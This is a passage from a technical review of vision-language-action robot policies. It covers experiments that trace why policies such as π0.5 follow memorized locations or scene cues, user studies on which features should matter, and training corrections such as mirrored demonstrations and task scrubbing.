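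|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image route | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Without the image route, π0.5 never reached the moved object, so the match between name and object had been guiding the arm in those 29 episodes. Without the direct route, π0.5 reached the object more than twice as often. With the two excluded tasks included, the number of episodes in which it did so rose from 43 to 104. The same instruction therefore steered the arm towards the object through the image route and towards the object's old place through the direct route.

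Masking puts a network in a condition that did not occur in training, so the fall from 29 to 0 could by itself be a sign of damage. But damage is a poor explanation for the rise in completed tasks from 15 to 81 when the direct route was blocked. That rise required no further training, so π0.5 already had the skill to fetch many of the objects it had been missing. This is evidence that it meets the requirement in Shah and colleagues' definition that a model be capable of the intended task.

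The direct route only partly explains why the gripper goes to the training place. With both routes blocked, no information from the instruction can reach the action tokens, yet the gripper still closed there in 86 of 200 episodes. In this test, the training place is also where the scene's usual target stood, so the image alone may account for much of the tendency, with the instruction adding to it.

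Zhang and colleagues then tested what the direct route carries by giving the action tokens a different instruction from the image tokens. The route evidently carries something like a remembered location. In the alphabet soup task, the arm went to the soup's training location in 29 of 50 episodes when the action tokens received the soup instruction, and in 9 when they received another object's instruction or none. In the orange juice task, the arm went to a second object's training location in 16 of 50 episodes when the action tokens received that object's instruction, and never when they received the juice instruction or none.

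### Why the direct route looks harmless

In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the requested object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked and, in a separate run, in 213 of 250 episodes with the image route blocked instead. Either route is usually enough when the object is where it was in training, because finding the object and going to its memorized position lead the arm to the same place. The two lead to different places only when the object is moved, so testing only familiar scenes would make the direct route seem unimportant.

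π0 behaves differently. Blocking its direct route left the arm at the training place in 198 of 200 episodes, against 197 with nothing blocked. A further test suggests why. Zhang and colleagues replaced the requested object's name with that of another visible object and measured how much each image token changed. In π0.5, the tokens for the two named objects typically changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the rest of the image. In π0, they changed only about half as much as the rest. π0's image route apparently has little information about where the named object is, so removing the competing route does not help.

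The masking results also show that a map of the action tokens' attention can miss a change in behavior. When Zhang and colleagues blocked π0.5's direct route, the attention from its action tokens to the moved object barely changed, but the arm reached the object more than twice as often.

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on all four original LIBERO suites, with 200 episodes per cell. They blocked the exchange between image and instruction tokens in both directions, and separately stopped the action tokens from using the instruction or the image. The table gives success rates in percent.

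| Policy and what was blocked | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, nothing | 98.5 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| π0.5, image–instruction exchange | 77.0 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| π0.5, instruction to action | 99.0 | 98.0 | 96.5 | 39.0 |
| π0.5, both of these | 70.5 | 46.0 | 10.5 | 71.5 |
| π0.5, image to action | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, nothing | 75.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 |
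| OpenVLA, image–instruction exchange | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, instruction to action | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, image to action | 44.0 | 32.5 | 16.0 | 1.0 |

Blocking π0.5's direct route did not reduce success on three of the four suites. The Goal result is the most informative because the policy can't do well there without the instruction. With the direct route blocked, it succeeded 96.5% of the time, so the instruction was reaching the action tokens through the image. With only the direct route open, success on Goal was 11.5%, about what guessing would achieve. On the Object suite, however, opening the direct route while the exchange was blocked raised success from 46.0% to 71.5%. Zhang and colleagues did their masking on the Object suite, so the direct route may have less influence on the other suites.

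The row with both blocks is a check on the method, because together they should have the same effect as removing the instruction. Its results are within 3 percentage points of Fang and colleagues' instruction-free results for π0.5 on every suite except Object, where they are about 11 points lower.

Results on the Long suite show the limits of masking experiments. Blocking the exchange alone reduced success to zero, but blocking the direct route as well raised it to 71.5%, so the exchange can't be essential to those tasks. Instruction tokens that have had no contact with the image may disrupt the action tokens, and blocking the direct route may prevent this. Shi and colleagues caution against equating failures caused by masking with those that occur naturally.

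OpenVLA's results differ because its input places the image patches before the words. Each token can use information only from the tokens before it, so the image tokens carry no information from the instruction. The words can therefore influence the action only directly, and blocking that route left the policy unable to complete any task. A policy of this design cannot have the same conflict between a route through the image tokens and a direct route.

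### Following a cue through the layers

Gerigk and colleagues examined a scene shortcut, using the two LIBERO tasks that each had their own camera viewpoint in training. With the viewpoints swapped, they measured whether a policy's internal state was closer to the instructed task or to the one that went with the viewpoint. They call the measure the action margin:

m(x) = (‖h(x) − c_task‖ − ‖h(x) − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

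h(x) is the average of the action tokens in the last layer for the test input x. c_task is the same average over training images with the matching instruction, and c_cue is the average over those with the matching viewpoint. The vertical bars denote distance. If h(x) is 8 units from c_task and 4 from c_cue, and the two averages are 10 units apart, the margin is (8 − 4) / 10 = 0.4. The margin is positive when h(x) is closer to the task associated with the viewpoint and negative when it is closer to the instructed task.

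The margin uses only the first image of each recording, so it requires no robot trials. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, its rank correlation with the models' tendency to take the shortcut was 0.83 (1 would be a perfect match).

Gerigk and colleagues then blocked the action tokens from one source of information in one layer at a time and calculated

Δm = m_full − m_knockout

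If blocking the image in some layer lowers the margin from 0.4 to 0.1, Δm is 0.3, and the image was pushing the state towards the shortcut there. In π0, SmolVLA and SmolVLA-V1, the image pushed towards the shortcut in the early layers. In SmolVLA's later layers, the instruction pushed the state back towards the requested task, but in the models more prone to the shortcut, this push was weak or even in the wrong direction. This fits the policies' behaviour, since π0 nearly always took the viewpoint shortcut and SmolVLA never did.

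The instruction's direct influence seems helpful here and harmful in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but the two findings are compatible. Gerigk and colleagues changed the camera but not the bowls' positions, so a policy that linked the instruction to a bowl's position in training would still have gone to the right bowl, and its margin would have looked like good instruction-following. Distinguishing a memorized position from instruction-following would require moving the bowls as well as the camera.

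The layer-by-layer results also concern the margin, not the arm's path. A state on the correct side of the margin can still produce a poor movement, as SmolVLA's low success rate in the same test suggests.

### Replacing the policy's internal state

Chen and colleagues first tested whether they could predict from π0.5's internal state which task it was about to perform. They took 45 episodes from the Goal suite in which an altered instruction had led the arm to do a different demonstrated task. For each, they recorded the internal state that the action tokens draw on, then computed the state that each of the ten training instructions would produce with the same image. In 34 of the 45 episodes, the closest match was the instruction for the task the arm performed, compared with 4 or 5 expected by chance. Matching the instructions by their wording identified the task in 22 episodes, so the state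 contained more than the similarity between sentences.

To test whether this state controls the arm, they ran π0.5 in one Object scene and, at every step, replaced its state with the one from the start of another task whose target was also in the scene. They tried all 50 possible pairs of tasks, four times each. The arm ended nearer the other task's target in 109 of 200 episodes, and in none of 200 controls that kept the original task's state. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 121 and none.

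However, no policy completed either the original task or the one whose state it had received. The replacement state stayed fixed at the first image of the other task, so the policy got no visual feedback on its own progress. The replacement also changed both the scene and the instruction, so the experiment can't show which one redirected the arm.

The results for individual pairs suggest that the state may have specified a place rather than an object. π0.5 went towards the new target in all four episodes for 25 pairs and in none for 21, while GR00T never did so for 19 pairs. In 20 of the 50 pairs, as in Jiang and colleagues' requests, the two targets share a training place, so an arm heading for that place would count as not redirected. That count is close to the 21 and 19 pairs that never redirected π0.5 and GR00T, but only 14 pairs failed to redirect either model, so shared places are unlikely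 to be the whole explanation.

Two further tests separated the effect of the instruction from that of the image. In the first, Chen and colleagues kept the image the same and, at a single step, replaced the state with the one for a different training instruction. The change in π0.5's planned movement pointed more towards the expert's movement for that instruction than towards those for other tasks (average cosine 0.44 against 0.18, where 1 means the same direction). The second test used recorded images from a real arm. Changing only the instruction part of the state gave the planned movement a new target in about three quarters of 48 pairs, while changing only the image part did so in about a fifth.

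These tests suggest that a policy's internal state includes a choice of target that the instruction can change. They don't show that this choice is a goal the rest of the policy then carries out, because they cover only a single planned movement rather than a completed task.

### Lost, unused or overridden

A policy that fails to fetch the named object may have lost the ability to find it, may find it but not use the result, or may have the result overridden by something else. The evidence favours different explanations for different policies.

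| Policy | Best-supported explanation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Overridden for several objects; weak grounding for BBQ sauce | Blocking the direct route more than doubles correct reaches |
| π0 | Lost | Attention from the name does not follow the object, and blocking the direct route does not help |
| π0-FAST | Probably lost | Attention from the name does not follow the object |
| OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA | Unclear | Little attention from the name to the moved object, but no comparable masking test |
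| GR00T N1.7 | Unclear | Probes recover the requested name, and replacing the state redirects the arm |

Jiang and colleagues' account is closest to "unused". They say the policy encodes the request, but the request does not control the action. They found that fine-tuning made the instruction tokens' representations vary more with the scene and less with the requested object, though they say this does not establish a cause. "Unused" is too strong for π0.5, at least in the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, because blocking the image route eliminated its correct reaches.

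The explanation also affects whether the term "goal misgeneralization" fits. π0.5 could find and fetch many of the moved objects once the competing route was gone, so its usual failure is a good candidate for the term. π0 never reached a moved object when its direct route was blocked. Its failures may be grounding errors, in which the arm goes to a familiar place because the policy can't locate the object named in the instruction.

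Masking could also help explain why π0.5 mostly took the scene shortcut in Jiang and colleagues' trials but the instruction shortcut in Zhang and colleagues'. Researchers could block the direct route in both versions while asking for a different object. If the version Jiang and colleagues used follows the scene, its arm should still go to the original object, but it should go there less often if the direct route was responsible.

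## Asking people which features should not matter

Tests of a policy's behaviour and internal state can show that it depends on a mug's colour, but not whether it should. If a policy trained with a red mug fails to fetch a blue one, the right correction depends on what the user wants, which can't be determined from the demonstrations. A user who would accept any mug would want the policy to ignore colour, but a user who keeps the blue mug for rinsing paintbrushes would not.

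Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, proposed asking the user which features should not matter. In their example, a factory has trained a robot on ceramic and metal mugs, and the robot crashes when its new owner sends it for a glass one. The owner may want the robot to treat all mugs alike, or may think of the glass one as a cup and not want it. Peng and colleagues call the material a task-irrelevant concept if it should not affect the task. A feature can be irrelevant to one user's task and important to another's, so researchers who treat a change as a nuisance in factor-by-factor tests are also assuming what users want.

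### From a failed trial to a question

The method has five steps.

1. The robot attempts the task in a new scene, and the user says whether it succeeded.
2. If it failed, the user demonstrates the task once in the same scene.
3. A program edits the scene in various ways and runs the policy in each version. It looks for the smallest edit that makes the policy act as the user did.
4. The user compares the failed run with the successful run in the edited scene, which Peng and colleagues call a counterfactual demonstration, and says whether the edited feature should matter.
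5. If it should not, the program copies the user's demonstration with other values of that feature, keeps the recorded actions, and fine-tunes the policy on the copies.

The third step solves this problem:

minimize over Δφ: Σ_{i,j} 1[Φ(s₀)_ij ≠ Φ(s_cf)_ij]

subject to |a_t^cf − a_t^h| < ε at every step t

Here s₀ is the scene in which the policy failed, Δφ is an edit, and s_cf is the edited scene. Φ is the list of a scene's features, where i is an object and j is one of its features, such as colour. The bracket is 1 for each feature that differs between the two scenes, so the sum is the number of changes. The second line requires the policy's action in the edited scene, a_t^cf, to stay within a tolerance ε of the user's action, a_t^h. The search only runs the policy, so it doesn't need access to the policy's weights or training data.

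Suppose a policy trained on demonstrations with a red mug fails on a blue mug with a bowl beside it. The user guides the arm to the blue mug once, and the program tries some edits.

| Edit | Features changed | Policy acts as the user did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| Bowl removed | 1 | No |
| Mug turned green | 1 | No |
| Mug turned red | 1 | Yes |
| Mug turned red and bowl removed | 2 | Yes |

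Two edits work, and the program picks the one with fewer changes. The user sees the arm fetch a red mug from the same spot and says whether the mug's colour should matter. If it shouldn't, and mugs can be red, green, blue or yellow, the demonstration becomes four, one for each colour, with identical movements. Otherwise, the policy trains only on the original.

Copying the movements works for colour because a red mug and a blue mug of the same shape need the same grasp. It would not work for position, which changes the movement needed. Peng and colleagues' list of editable features covers colours, shapes and added objects but not locations. If a policy fails because the mug is not where it was in training, the search will usually find no edit that helps, so the method can't diagnose the instruction shortcut.

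The search also does not distinguish wrong goals from lost skills. Changing the blue mug to red might restore success whether the arm had frozen beside the mug or had competently fetched the bowl instead, so someone would still have to watch the failed trial to tell which had happened.

### What 20 people could identify

Peng and colleagues tested the method in three simulated domains. In the simplest, an agent moves across a small picture to a coloured goal. In Minigrid, it picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. In VIMA, a robot arm puts one object on another. The objects come in 29 shapes and 81 colours or textures.

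A pilot in VIMA first tested whether people need help identifying the features that matter for a task. Five people tried to list them without seeing a counterfactual, and none did better than chance. Two listed too many features. For "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", they included the colours of both objects because they were unsure what would affect the robot. The other three listed too few. When the task was to put an object on a blue pan, they chose the destination's colour but not its shape, apparently because it didn't occur to them that the destination could be anything but a pan.

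The main study had 20 participants and 12 tasks, for 240 responses. In each task, the failure came from a change in an object's colour or shape, a new distractor, or something outside the feature list, such as a new location. Participants watched the failure, named the feature they thought responsible, and said whether it should matter for the stated task. Then they saw a counterfactual and answered again. They identified the right feature significantly more often with the counterfactual (p < .001 in every domain), and the improvement was largest in VIMA, which has the most features to choose from.

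Peng and colleagues call the design between-subject, which normally means separate groups see each condition, but they report that every participant answered each task before and after seeing the counterfactual. Some of the improvement could therefore come from answering a second time, and no group did so without seeing the counterfactual. Their chi-squared test also treats the answers as independent, although each person gave many, so the result is probably less certain than the p-value suggests. Some benefit is still plausible, because showing people two scenes that differ in one feature makes the answer much easier to find.

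Participants also had to judge whether the feature should matter, and the counterfactual provides fewer clues about this. When the task's wording made the feature important, as in "go to the blue object", participants correctly rejected the proposed edit in 79% of cases. They answered differently when the wording left the feature open (p < .001), so they were not treating every feature as irrelevant.

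The other 21% could do harm. If a user who wants only the blue mug mistakenly says that colour doesn't matter, the program will produce demonstrations of the arm fetching red, green and yellow mugs. Training on those would teach the policy to ignore colour, so the correction would give the robot a wrong goal.

The fine-tuning experiments don't measure this risk, because they include only tasks in which the changed feature really was irrelevant. On those tasks, policies performed better when the feedback was more accurate. Peng and colleagues simulated this feedback by editing the correct feature as often as participants had identified it in that domain, and a random feature otherwise, rather than using each participant's own answers.

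The experimenters also wrote the tasks and decided which answers were right, so the 79% measures how well people applied someone else's stated wish, which may be easier or harder than working out their own.

### What the method takes for granted

An oracle that already knew how to do each task supplied the study's demonstrations. A person might approach the mug from the other side or pause on the way. The policy could then fetch the mug in the edited scene and still fail the test, because the formula compares actions step by step. Peng and colleagues mention that the formula could use distances between whole paths instead, but they did not test the search with human demonstrations.

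They also gave the program its list of features and an image editor that could change any of them. If the policy relies on something missing from the list, such as a shadow, the search can't identify it. Long lists also slow the search, because the program tries the edits one by one. With four objects in VIMA, there are 432 ways to change a single shape or colour and nearly 79,000 ways to change two.

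The study tested policies only in simulation, where the program can turn a mug red and rerun the policy. With a real arm, someone would have to swap the mug for each candidate edit, or build a simulation close enough to reality that the policy fails in it for the same reason.

### Newer user studies

Unlike Peng and colleagues' study, the later *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned people to separate groups. All 70 participants watched an agent in a simple video game fail to make coffee after something in its surroundings had changed. One of the two groups also saw generated images of the scene in which the agent would have chosen the right action. A model that predicts earlier scenes from later ones produced these images, so the researchers didn't need a list of features to edit.

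Participants identified the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

| What had changed | Correct with images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Essential object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Essential object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| Non-essential object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
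| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The images helped in every scenario, which supports Peng and colleagues' claim with a stronger design. But the last scenario is the closest to a shortcut, because the agent had come to depend on an object that the task did not require. Even with the images, almost three quarters of participants failed to identify it. People seem to look for causes among the things that ought to matter, which is a problem for any method that relies on them to notice when an agent depends on something irrelevant. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained their agents to be brittle, and they did not ask participants whether the feature should matter.

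Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, put a related question to people teaching a real robot. Their robot uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers how much a person values various features from the person's demonstrations. Someone showing it how to carry a coffee mug might pass a laptop at a different distance each time. That could mean the distance doesn't matter to them, or that they were busy keeping the mug upright. Merker and colleagues describe the ambiguity with this model:

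P(path) ∝ exp(Σ_i β_i θ_i φ_i(path))

φ_i measures a feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop, θ_i is how much the person values that feature, and β_i is how much attention they paid to it. If β_i is zero, the value of θ_i has no effect on the demonstrations, so the robot can't learn it from them. Their program looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person had been attending to them. The robot then names such a feature as one it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations.

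Twelve people guided a Franka arm by hand under three conditions. In one, the robot asked for demonstrations without explanation. In another, it first showed what it had learned so far, and in the third, it named the feature it was unsure about. Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards. The other two conditions made it worse, by 0.018 and 0.016. After only watching the robot, participants often misidentified the neglected feature, which agrees with Peng and colleagues' finding that watching a failure does not reliably reveal its cause.

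Most of that small gain depended on the program giving a feature more weight in learning from the new demonstrations once the robot had named it. Without this weighting, the change was −0.017 even with an explanation, and when all three conditions used the weighting, the differences between them were no longer significant. Naming the feature seems to help largely because the program can then link the new demonstrations to that feature.

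Participants knew from the start that all four features mattered, and the robot always named the right one, so the study doesn't test whether people can tell relevant features from irrelevant ones. For future work, Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether an uncertain feature matters.

### Letting a language model make the first guess

Much of what people want from a robot is common sense, so a language model may be able to answer some of these questions for them. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 an instruction such as "bring me a fruit" and had it choose the relevant objects and colours. A program then replaced the camera image with a mask that marked only those objects. The policy never received information about distractors or the colour of the table, so it could not learn to rely on them.

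Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked 18 people to list the relevant features for simulated tasks, either from scratch or by correcting GPT-4's lists. Starting from GPT-4's lists took significantly less time (p < .001), and policies trained on uncorrected and corrected lists performed about equally well. But three of the researchers had defined the correct features for the test, so that result may mainly show that GPT-4's lists matched theirs. A Spot robot, a four-legged machine with an arm, also learned two tasks, fetching fruit and throwing away drinks, from one demonstration each. The researchers say that it succeeded consistently but give no success rates, and the robot test involved no study participants.

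An instruction often leaves out a preference that the user's behaviour reveals. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, give the example of someone who steers the robot around a drill on the floor but straight across a shirt, although the instruction mentions neither. Their program describes both scenes to GPT-4, which proposes preferences that might explain the difference, such as avoiding electronics, and assigns each a probability. If the probabilities are too evenly spread, the robot asks the user. The measure is entropy:

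H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

where p_k is the probability of the k-th preference. A split of 90% to 10% gives about 0.5 bits, below their threshold of 1, so the robot accepts the likelier preference. Four equally likely preferences give 2 bits, so it asks.

In one study, 12 participants found stating a preference in words significantly less effortful and frustrating than editing a list of features. Simulated policies trained with their answers also did better than policies that relied on the instruction alone. In separate tests without users, the language model's guesses significantly improved performance in only four of nine tasks. Peng, Bobu and colleagues also ran the system on a Spot robot, which learned to avoid a laptop after a demonstration of avoiding a drill, but they chose the preference themselves.

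This arrangement reduces the number of questions, but it fails when the model is confident and wrong. A model that confidently predicts any clean mug will do would not ask about the one reserved for paintbrushes. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, use a language model to identify missing features without any human input, and test the method on simulated and real robots. This spares users effort but also removes their chance to correct the model's assumptions.

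### Searching for failures without asking anyone

Other researchers have automated the search for scene changes that make a policy fail. For *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a second policy to look for such changes, including new object colours, table colours and lighting. They first recorded some successes and failures and trained a network to map scenes so that those with similar outcomes were close together. The second policy could then search this map without running the robot each time.

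Given pairs of one success and one failure, the method ranked the failure as riskier about 81% of the time, averaged over three simulated tasks. The best vision-language model tested did so 54% of the time. Fine-tuning on the failures the method ranked highest raised a simulated policy's accuracy from 67.9% to 92.8%. Fine-tuning on all known failures raised it to 85.5% and used about seven times as much data. On a real arm, the method also correctly ranked an object it had not seen before.

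*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches over object shapes instead. Small deformations made grasping policies fail badly. Losing grip on a deformed object suggests a capability failure, so this kind of search may reveal little about a policy's goals.

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varies 25 numbers that describe a LIBERO scene, including object positions, camera angle, lighting and table colour. It runs the policy four times in each scene and favours scenes where the policy usually fails but succeeds at least once. A success is evidence that the task is possible and within the policy's ability. The search also rewards variety, so that it doesn't keep finding the same weakness.

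Zhao, Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned each policy on its own successful attempts. Averaged over the original tasks and three sets of difficult scenes, π0.5's success rose from 67.2% to 80.9%. A simpler search without the reward for variety reached 79.1%, so for π0.5 the variety added little. On a real arm, π0.5 had often moved its gripper to the same empty area beside the target bowl. After fine-tuning, it went to the bowl more consistently. The repeated error suggests that π0.5 had memorized a location, although a mismatch between the simulation and the real camera could also cause it.

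These searches find what a policy depends on, but the researchers decide in advance what it should ignore. Zhao, Chen and colleagues do keep the scene consistent with the instruction. If the instruction mentions the bowl next to the plate and the search moves the two apart, a program makes the smallest correction that puts them back together. This can't preserve a preference that the instruction leaves out. Few users would object to a robot that ignores lighting or camera angle. But when the feature is an object's colour, as in some of RoboMD's tests, the same fine-tuning could remove a distinction that the owner wanted.

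| Work | Who decides what should matter | People in the study | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | User, after seeing a counterfactual | 20, plus 5 in the pilot | None |
| Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues | Language model, with optional corrections | 18 | Spot, without participants |
| Peng, Bobu and colleagues | Language model, or the user when it is unsure | 12 | Spot, without participants |
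| Singh and colleagues | Not tested | 70 | None |
| Merker and colleagues | Researchers, who told participants | 12 | Franka arm, taught by participants |
| Sagar and colleagues | Researchers | None | UR5e arm |
| Zhao, Chen and colleagues | Researchers | None | Jaco arm |

Only Merker and colleagues had participants teach a physical robot, and those participants didn't have to decide which features mattered. An automated search could find a suspicious feature and the user could then decide whether it matters, but none of these studies combines the two on a real arm.

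## Corrections made through data and training

In the red mug example, "go left" fits the recordings only because the mug is always on the left. If the mug were on the right in 200 of 1,000 recordings, "go left" would be wrong in those 200, and training would push the policy away from it. The most direct way to correct a shortcut is therefore to add cases in which the misleading cue and the intended goal require different actions.

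The cases to add depend on the shortcut. To counter the instruction shortcut, recordings must pair the same request with different movements, for example by placing the mug in different spots. To counter the scene shortcut, they must pair the same table with different requests. Generated camera views and user-approved colour changes apply the same principle to viewpoint and colour. Recordings that contradict the shortcut are not always necessary. In Xing and colleagues' test, adding a third object filmed from both viewpoints removed a camera shortcut, even though the new recordings were still consistent with that shortcut. Some methods therefore leave the recordings unchanged and change how the policy learns from them.

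### The same instruction in a rearranged scene

Chen and colleagues designed Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT) to counter the instruction shortcut. It pairs each demonstration with another that has the same instruction but requires a different movement. In LIBERO, a program makes the second demonstration from the first:

1. It mirrors the positions of the objects, for example from left to right, but leaves the robot where it is.
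2. It mirrors the gripper's path in the same way and keeps the commands that open and close it.
3. A controller steers the simulated arm along the mirrored path and records how the gripper actually moves.
4. The program keeps the recording only if the task succeeds.

The replay is needed because the robot's base stays in place. The arm has to bend differently to reach the mirrored positions, so flipping the recorded commands might not produce a working movement.

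Training then uses both demonstrations in the same update:

L_pair = E[L(o, l, A) + L(o′, l, A′)]

L is the ordinary imitation error, l is the shared instruction, and the primes mark the mirrored observation and movement. The formula has no term comparing the two demonstrations. Drawing them separately in the same proportions would push the network in the same direction on average, so any benefit of pairing must come from details of the training process. Chen and colleagues also gave both halves of a pair the same random noise, and pairing changed the balance between original and mirrored examples. They say they cannot separate these effects.

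The table shows π0.5's success rate, in percent, on LIBERO-PRO's Position test, which swaps objects' positions. Each row is the average of three training runs in which the language model was kept fixed while the vision encoder and action module were trained.

| Training data | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 52.7 | 38.3 | 41.3 | 12.7 | 36 |
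| With mirrored demonstrations | 72.1 | 71.1 | 51.8 | 29.5 | 56 |
| With mirrored demonstrations, in pairs | 74.4 | 70.8 | 55.5 | 34.7 | 59 |

Most of the improvement came from the new demonstrations and only about 3 points from the pairing. Success on the original tasks barely changed. The policy had not trained on the test layouts, since even the closest mirrored layout differed from a test layout by an average of 6.4 cm per object.

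The results depend on the training recipe, however. When Chen and colleagues trained all of π0.5, Position success on the Goal suite was 35.8%, compared with 34.2% for the official version, which was not retrained under matching conditions.

They also repeated their 381 targeted tests. π0.5 did the changed task correctly or nearly so in 48% of episodes, up from 27%, and followed a familiar behaviour in 47%, down from 69%. On the Goal suite, the share of episodes with no recognizable aim rose from 5% to 12.5%, so weakening a wrong goal sometimes left the policy without a competent alternative.

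The correction was also largely specific to destinations. When the instruction named a new destination in the Spatial suite, the official π0.5 completed the old placement in 29 of 30 episodes and the ECT version in 3. When the instruction named a different object, both versions usually still picked up the bowl. Every Spatial instruction in the training data names the same black bowl, and mirroring the scene doesn't change that, so training still didn't require the policy to use the object's name.

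### Using existing and physical demonstrations

CALVIN's training environments have their drawers, sliders and switches in different places, so its recordings contain the same instruction with different movements. Chen and colleagues paired these existing recordings, and π0.5's rate of completing five tasks in a row in an environment absent from training rose from 58% to 76%. When they also added constructed demonstrations, the rate was 71%, but the number of training steps was fixed, so the policy saw only about a quarter of that larger collection. Each figure comes from a single training run.

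In an experiment on a real UR5e arm, each policy learned from 400 hand-guided demonstrations of putting one of four objects in a box. One policy learned from 100 demonstrations per object in a single layout. The other policies learned from 25 per object in each of four layouts, the original and three mirrored versions of it.

| Test on the real arm | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, in pairs |
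|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Objects and box in new positions | 3 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| New object in a new position | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Two cans swapped | 4 of 20 | 12 of 14 | 20 of 20 |

The swapped-cans test used replacement four-layout policies, trained without the layout that matched the test. Rearranging the table accounts for most of the gain from 3 to 35 successes, but the last 5 could be due to chance. Training on four layouts also gives the arm practice over more of the table, so some of the improvement may be in skill rather than in the choice of target.

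### When two scenes look too similar

In their first attempt on the Object suite, Chen and colleagues mirrored each scene from front to back, and the policy's success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The table shows the results of this and later attempts, which used separate small training runs on that suite alone.

| Added demonstrations | Original tasks | Position test |
|---|---|---|
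| None | 94.2% | 0.0% |
| Mirrored front to back | 23.8% | 3.0% |
| Mirrored left to right | 93.2% | 1.0% |
| Mirrored front to back, then shifted | 97.4% | 1.6% |
| Mirrored both ways, then shifted | 95.6% | 7.6% |

Front-to-back mirroring changes the required movement but leaves the most noticeable objects in similar parts of the image, so the policy trained on two different movements for the same instruction and nearly the same picture. Shifting the objects after mirroring made the pictures easier to tell apart, and ordinary success recovered.

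If the policy had simply failed to distinguish the two scenes, it would still have succeeded about half the time by chance. Its success rate was only 24%, so the conflicting examples may also have disrupted the movement, perhaps by making the arm switch paths partway through. Front-to-back mirroring produced one of the four layouts on the real arm and did no comparable harm there. This suggests that the similarity of the images matters more than the direction of the mirroring.

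The new example must therefore require a different action and show the policy which action is right. Even then, the Position scores in these runs stayed below 8%. Chen and colleagues reached the 71% in the main experiment only after they combined the three constructions that had preserved ordinary success and trained on all four suites together.

### The same scene with a different instruction

Counterfactual relabelling adds other requests that the robot could have carried out in the same scene. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this without new recordings. A large vision-language model takes an image from an existing recording, such as one of a robot putting corn in a pot, and proposes an alternative, such as putting the corn on a plate. Other models turn this into a simple command, such as "move the corn to the plate", and generate a matching movement.

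A policy that follows simple commands is easier to train because the command almost fully determines the movement. Glossop and colleagues explain the benefit with a lower bound on the information that instructions and actions share once the image is known:

I(l; a | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | l, o)

Here c is the simple command. The bound is zero if each image comes with only one command, and 2 bits if each image comes with four equally common commands, each determined by the full instruction. This complements Lian and colleagues' upper limit, which is zero when a scene has only one task.

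Glossop and colleagues generated 500,000 instructions and movements from the 60,000 recordings in the Bridge dataset, then tested two policies on a real arm that were identical except that only one was trained with the relabelled data. In scenes with distractors, the relabelled data doubled the success rate. Without distractors, the two policies did about equally well, which is consistent with the data improving how the policy chose objects rather than how it handled them. The ordinary policy often wavered between plausible actions, such as placing an object in the pot or on the cloth. This behavior is closer to indecision than to competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

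The generated labels contain many errors. Eleven people checked a sample from the method's robot navigation data and judged about 70% of the alternative labels correct. There is no comparable figure for the arm. The method also produces no new images, so the policy learns how to begin the alternative movement but is never trained on images of the scene once that movement is under way.

### Reversing the gradient for visual cues

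Task scrubbing, the method that Gerigk and colleagues propose, makes a visual cue less convenient for the policy to use. During training, they attach a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the image features alone. The total error is

L = L_action + w L_task

where L_action is the error in the movement, L_task is the classifier's error, and w sets the balance between them. Training normally follows the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each parameter to reduce an error. The classifier does this, but the part of the network that processes the image receives the gradient of L_task with its sign reversed:

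change in vision parameters ∝ −(∇L_action − w∇L_task)

The vision part therefore learns features that help with the movement but make the task harder to identify. For example, if a brown background always appears with the task of placing a block on the left, the classifier learns to identify the task from the background, and the vision part keeps changing how it represents the background. The instruction remains a stable guide to the task, so the policy comes to rely on it more.

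The table gives percentages before and after scrubbing for a selection of the tests introduced with the pooled datasets.

| Cue and policy | Shortcut rate | Success when cue and instruction conflict | Success on familiar combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint, SmolVLA | 0 → 0 | 10 → 73 | 62 → 74 |
| Viewpoint, MiniVLA | 100 → 0 | 0 → 26 | 50 → 44 |
| Viewpoint, π0 | 99 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 70 → 69 |
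| Viewpoint, π0.5 | 100 → 28 | 0 → 28 | 66 → 45 |
| Background, π0 | 100 → 0 | 0 → 62 | 94 → 85 |
| Background, π0.5 | 100 → 39 | 0 → 39 | 97 → 57 |
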